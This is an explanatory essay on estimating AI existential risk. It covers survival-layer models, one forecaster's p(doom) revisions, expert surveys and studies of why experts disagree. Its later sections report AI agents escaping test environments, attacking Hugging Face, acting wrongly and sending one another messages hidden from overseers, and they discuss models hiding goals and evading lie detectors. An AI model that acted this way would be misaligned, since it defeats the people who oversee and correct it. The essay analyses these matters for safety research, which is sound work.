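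The first calculation also ignores other routes to disaster. If there were a second, independent route that was also 33% likely, the probability of doom would be 55%. The second calculation ignores other ways to survive, and it underestimates the chance of survival if someone estimates the steps separately when they have a common cause. For example, all five steps might succeed if governments take the danger seriously and fail otherwise. If each step were then 80% likely on its own, humanity's chance of survival would also be 80%.

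Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy mostly argue from how many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith and Dung each set out a series of premises that together lead to disaster. Some of the gap between pessimists and moderates may come from how they structure their arguments rather than from the evidence.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the structure explicit in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

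1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
3. Extremely powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
4. People reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

Any one of these layers is enough for survival, so doom happens only if all four fail. The probability of doom is the product of the four failure rates, each estimated assuming the earlier layers have failed. The table shows the results for five imaginary people.

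| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Probability of doom** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The three philosophers reject the strong optimist's numbers because they see serious problems with every layer. More computing power has kept giving AI new abilities, and even millions of human-level AIs could be a threat if they ran much of the economy and its weapons. A ban would require rival countries to give up something valuable. AIs may compete with people for resources, and oversight has to keep working as AI improves. They conclude the probability of doom is at least 5%.

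One argument that the chance of doom is at least 5% assumes an 80% chance that barriers or a ban will stop extremely powerful AI. To keep the chance of doom below 5%, alignment or oversight would have to succeed more than 75% of the time in the other 20% of cases, which the argument's proponents consider a strong commitment. But a 50% chance that alignment succeeds, and a 50% chance that oversight succeeds if alignment fails, together give 75%. The argument is stronger against someone who claims that the chance of doom is below 1%, because each of those two chances would then have to be about 78%.

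Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities turns moderate disagreements into huge ones. The paper says the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of their probabilities of doom. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of three. The paper also gives a 24–81% probability of doom for a person who thinks each layer has a 5–25% chance of success. The lower figure should be 32%, the probability that four layers all fail when each has a 75% chance of failing.

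The conditional probabilities are hard to judge. A moderate optimist might think oversight has a 50% chance of working in general. But if alignment has already failed, the AI may be hiding its goals, which makes oversight harder. If oversight then has only a 20% chance of working, the probability of doom rises from 6.25% to 10%.

The paper counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy over the next few thousand years, but not a future where AIs govern while leaving people free to run their own lives. Its figures therefore can't be compared directly with forecasts for 2100.

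*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to the paper, observes that debates about AI risk usually assume that humanity will survive and ask what could destroy it. Cappelen and his colleagues instead start from destruction and ask what could prevent it. The starting point matters only if the list of possibilities is incomplete, because leaving out a survival story makes doom look too likely, while leaving out a route to disaster makes it look too unlikely. The paper allows for other survival stories. If the pessimist gave an unlisted one a 20% chance, his probability of doom would fall from 66% to 52%.

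In the model, if better research raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 75%, that layer's failure rate would halve, and the alignment fan's estimate of the risk would fall from 21.6% to 10.8%. The paper suggests that treating AIs as partners and giving them rights might also help, because they would have less reason to fight people.

### One forecaster, two methods

A person's estimate can change a lot without much new evidence. Liam Robins, whose post reports the superforecasters' median, put his p(doom) at 3.38% in 2025 and 17.42% in August 2026.

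Robins considers eleven claims collected by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI doom. Each claim is a reason to reject the case for doom, for example that AGI isn't coming soon or that people can align a superintelligence. In 2025, Robins used his probabilities for these claims to calculate a 37.5% chance of doom. In 2026, he calculated 42.2%.

In 2025 he thought 37.5% was far too high and cut it more than tenfold. His reasons were that earlier predictions of the end of the world had been wrong, that superforecasters expected humanity to be fine, and that AI developers and officials seemed calm. In 2026 he kept only the superforecasters. He used their median probability, 0.88%, that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and gave it a weight of 60%:

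0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If Robins had kept the old adjustment, his new probabilities for the eleven claims would have raised his estimate from 3.4% to only about 4.1%. The other 13 percentage points of the increase came from changing the method. Averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given about 4.9%. Robins says that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged logarithmically.

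He trusts superforecasters less partly because they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, though neither group has a track record of predicting extinction.

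### What surveys ask

Bensinger's 2021 survey, which tried to separate the danger that more research could remove from the rest, received 44 replies. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* gives these averages:

| Cause of a drastic loss of the future's value | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity not doing enough technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |

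Bensinger suggested imagining "enough" research as ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrived. A high answer to the first question is therefore hopeful in one respect, because it means such an effort would probably have prevented the catastrophe. One respondent gave 98% and 96%, and so thought disaster almost certain and blamed nearly all of it on too little research. Another gave 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but so were many other things.

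A respondent who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the gap. Whoever builds the AI might apply a good solution badly or ignore it, safety might always reduce performance, so that safer systems lose out to competitors, or alignment might be impossible. These problems need different remedies, and better technical research addresses only part of the problem.

The sample was small, and people's views may have affected whether they replied. Bensinger had predicted that, on a question similar to the survey's first, at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did.

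Differences between surveys can also be large. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and Schuett, 2021) questioned 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. The median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI was only 10%, although the survey covered catastrophe from any cause and so should have produced higher figures than Bensinger's. The two surveys defined catastrophe somewhat differently and reached different people, and either difference could explain the gap.

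The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked many of its questions under different scenarios for the speed of AI progress. That helps isolate the danger posed by fast progress, but it doesn't show what forecasters think more safety work would achieve. The safety leaders' question from February 2026 didn't specify the speed of progress or the amount of safety work. Bensinger's older survey is still more informative than these newer ones about whether pessimists think effort is futile.

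Some disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of the AI experts it surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that many different goals would give an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This doesn't show that learning the ideas would persuade them, since people who find a danger implausible have less reason to read about it.

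### Where the arguments part

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project involving 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Months of structured discussion did little to narrow the disagreement.

*Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, looks for where such arguments diverge. Its three authors used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated premises. They then sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions.

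The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared over 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different speakers and found that 82% had contradictory conclusions. They then searched the contradictory pairs for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

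| Type of premise | Expected share of root disagreements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

(The expected shares assume that people disagree about each type of premise in proportion to how often it appears.)

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about what will happen and what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether having many good AIs could make it possible to recover from a bad one's failures. Pessimists tended to think AI's abilities and goals emerge in ways its makers can't foresee, while optimists saw AI as a designed product that won't have dangerous drives unless people put them there.

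If that is right, evidence could bring the two sides closer, though it may arrive too late. The study covers the reasons people give in public on one podcast, which may not be the reasons that convinced them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they were judging only how well the models had extracted the arguments, which is easier than deciding what two people fundamentally disagree about. Even people who agree that extinction is unacceptable can disagree about how much risk to take for longer lives, as the debate over Bostrom's surgery analogy showed.

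### Researchers who became more hopeful

Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had expected, and he is optimistic about using AIs to supervise stronger ones. His estimate of the odds of extinction fell by a factor of about twelve, measured from the middle of his old range to the middle of his new one. To justify that change, the evidence must be about twelve times as likely if humanity survives as if it goes extinct.

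Two people can see the same test results and disagree about the probability of doom because they have different beliefs about how present behaviour relates to future behaviour. Suppose good behaviour from today's models would be 90% likely if later models will also be safe, and 7.5% likely if they won't be. Seeing good behaviour should lower a 45% probability of doom to about 6.5%. But today's models might behave well either way because they are weak. If good behaviour would be 60% likely even when later models will be dangerous, the probability should fall only to 35%.

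Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on AI safety at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, left his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He gives his reasons in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, though he says he isn't fully convinced. He argues that models learn what people consider good from human writing, and that modest training then pushes them towards it. Several results support him:

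- In a test where an AI stock trader was tempted to use inside information, instructions strongly discouraging misconduct reduced it to nearly zero.
- Researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its lies from 25% to 5%. The detector kept working throughout the training.
- Models cheat on their training tasks less than he expected, and admit it when asked.

These results are good evidence that developers can make present models more reliable. Yudkowsky predicts that training with a lie detector will teach models to evade it, but here it apparently didn't. The results are much weaker evidence of robustness. The instructions worked on the stock-trading model because somebody had thought of that kind of misconduct, and a more capable model might evade a detector that a weaker one can't.

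Garriga-Alonso considers the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide a plot in their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and that nobody has seen them plotting a takeover there. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that present models are already scheming, but it doesn't rule out dangerous aims that appear only when a model becomes able to act on them.

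He also thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve safeguards gradually along with their models. But he told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, and Greenblatt both expect the crucial difficulty to come with superhuman systems. Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, since they would have to make their systems millions of times safer. Russell could therefore expect a bad outcome even if he agreed with Garriga-Alonso about the science.

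*(Somewhat) More Optimistic* attributes its optimism partly to Dalrymple's tweeted announcement and partly to work at Redwood Research. Treating the tweet and the optimism of readers it persuaded as separate evidence would count the same evidence more than once.

Others became more pessimistic. *Have we already lost?*, a 2026 post, describes this change in its author and the people around them. One consolation it gives is that fast progress had turned abstract worries into concrete ones, which are harder to dismiss.

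### The incidents of 2026

More concrete evidence emerged by the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Robins reports that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted they couldn't prevent their models from breaking out of closed test environments and causing harm. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests.

The unauthorised actions show poor robustness, because developers had trained these models to behave well and the training didn't hold when the models worked as agents that could do damage. Robins adds that AI systems did things they admitted were wrong and sent one another messages designed to be invisible to human overseers. This behaviour weakens two of Garriga-Alonso's arguments. A model that understands human values may still act against them, and people can't rely on reading a model's reasoning if models have other ways to communicate.

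But the incidents don't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake. They also didn't kill anyone, and people found out and responded. Robins therefore lowered his probability that greater intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%, and raised his probability that people would identify and stop a misaligned AGI from 20% to 30%.

In March, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reported that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. GPT-6.1 Astra, which was later shelved, did worse in tests than an older model. This one comparison shows that improvement isn't automatic, though it doesn't overturn the trend. The decision to shelve the model is mildly encouraging because the tests found a fault and the company acted on it, but it isn't evidence about faults that the tests would miss.

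None of this settles the main disagreement, because both sides expected failures of this kind. People who hope to learn by trial and error expect visible failures that humanity survives, and Yudkowsky expects weaker systems to go wrong before a stronger one kills everyone. A better test would be whether safeguards developed for one generation of models still work on more capable ones. If the fixes prompted by the July attack kept working for several generations, Yudkowsky's position would look weaker. If each generation needed new fixes and its faults were harder to find, Dalrymple would have reason to raise his estimate again.

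The results may also stay mixed. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that developers will probably end up in a fairly ambiguous situation, which it warns could be fatal. They would have to either gamble on a superhuman system or hold it back without clear evidence that it was dangerous.
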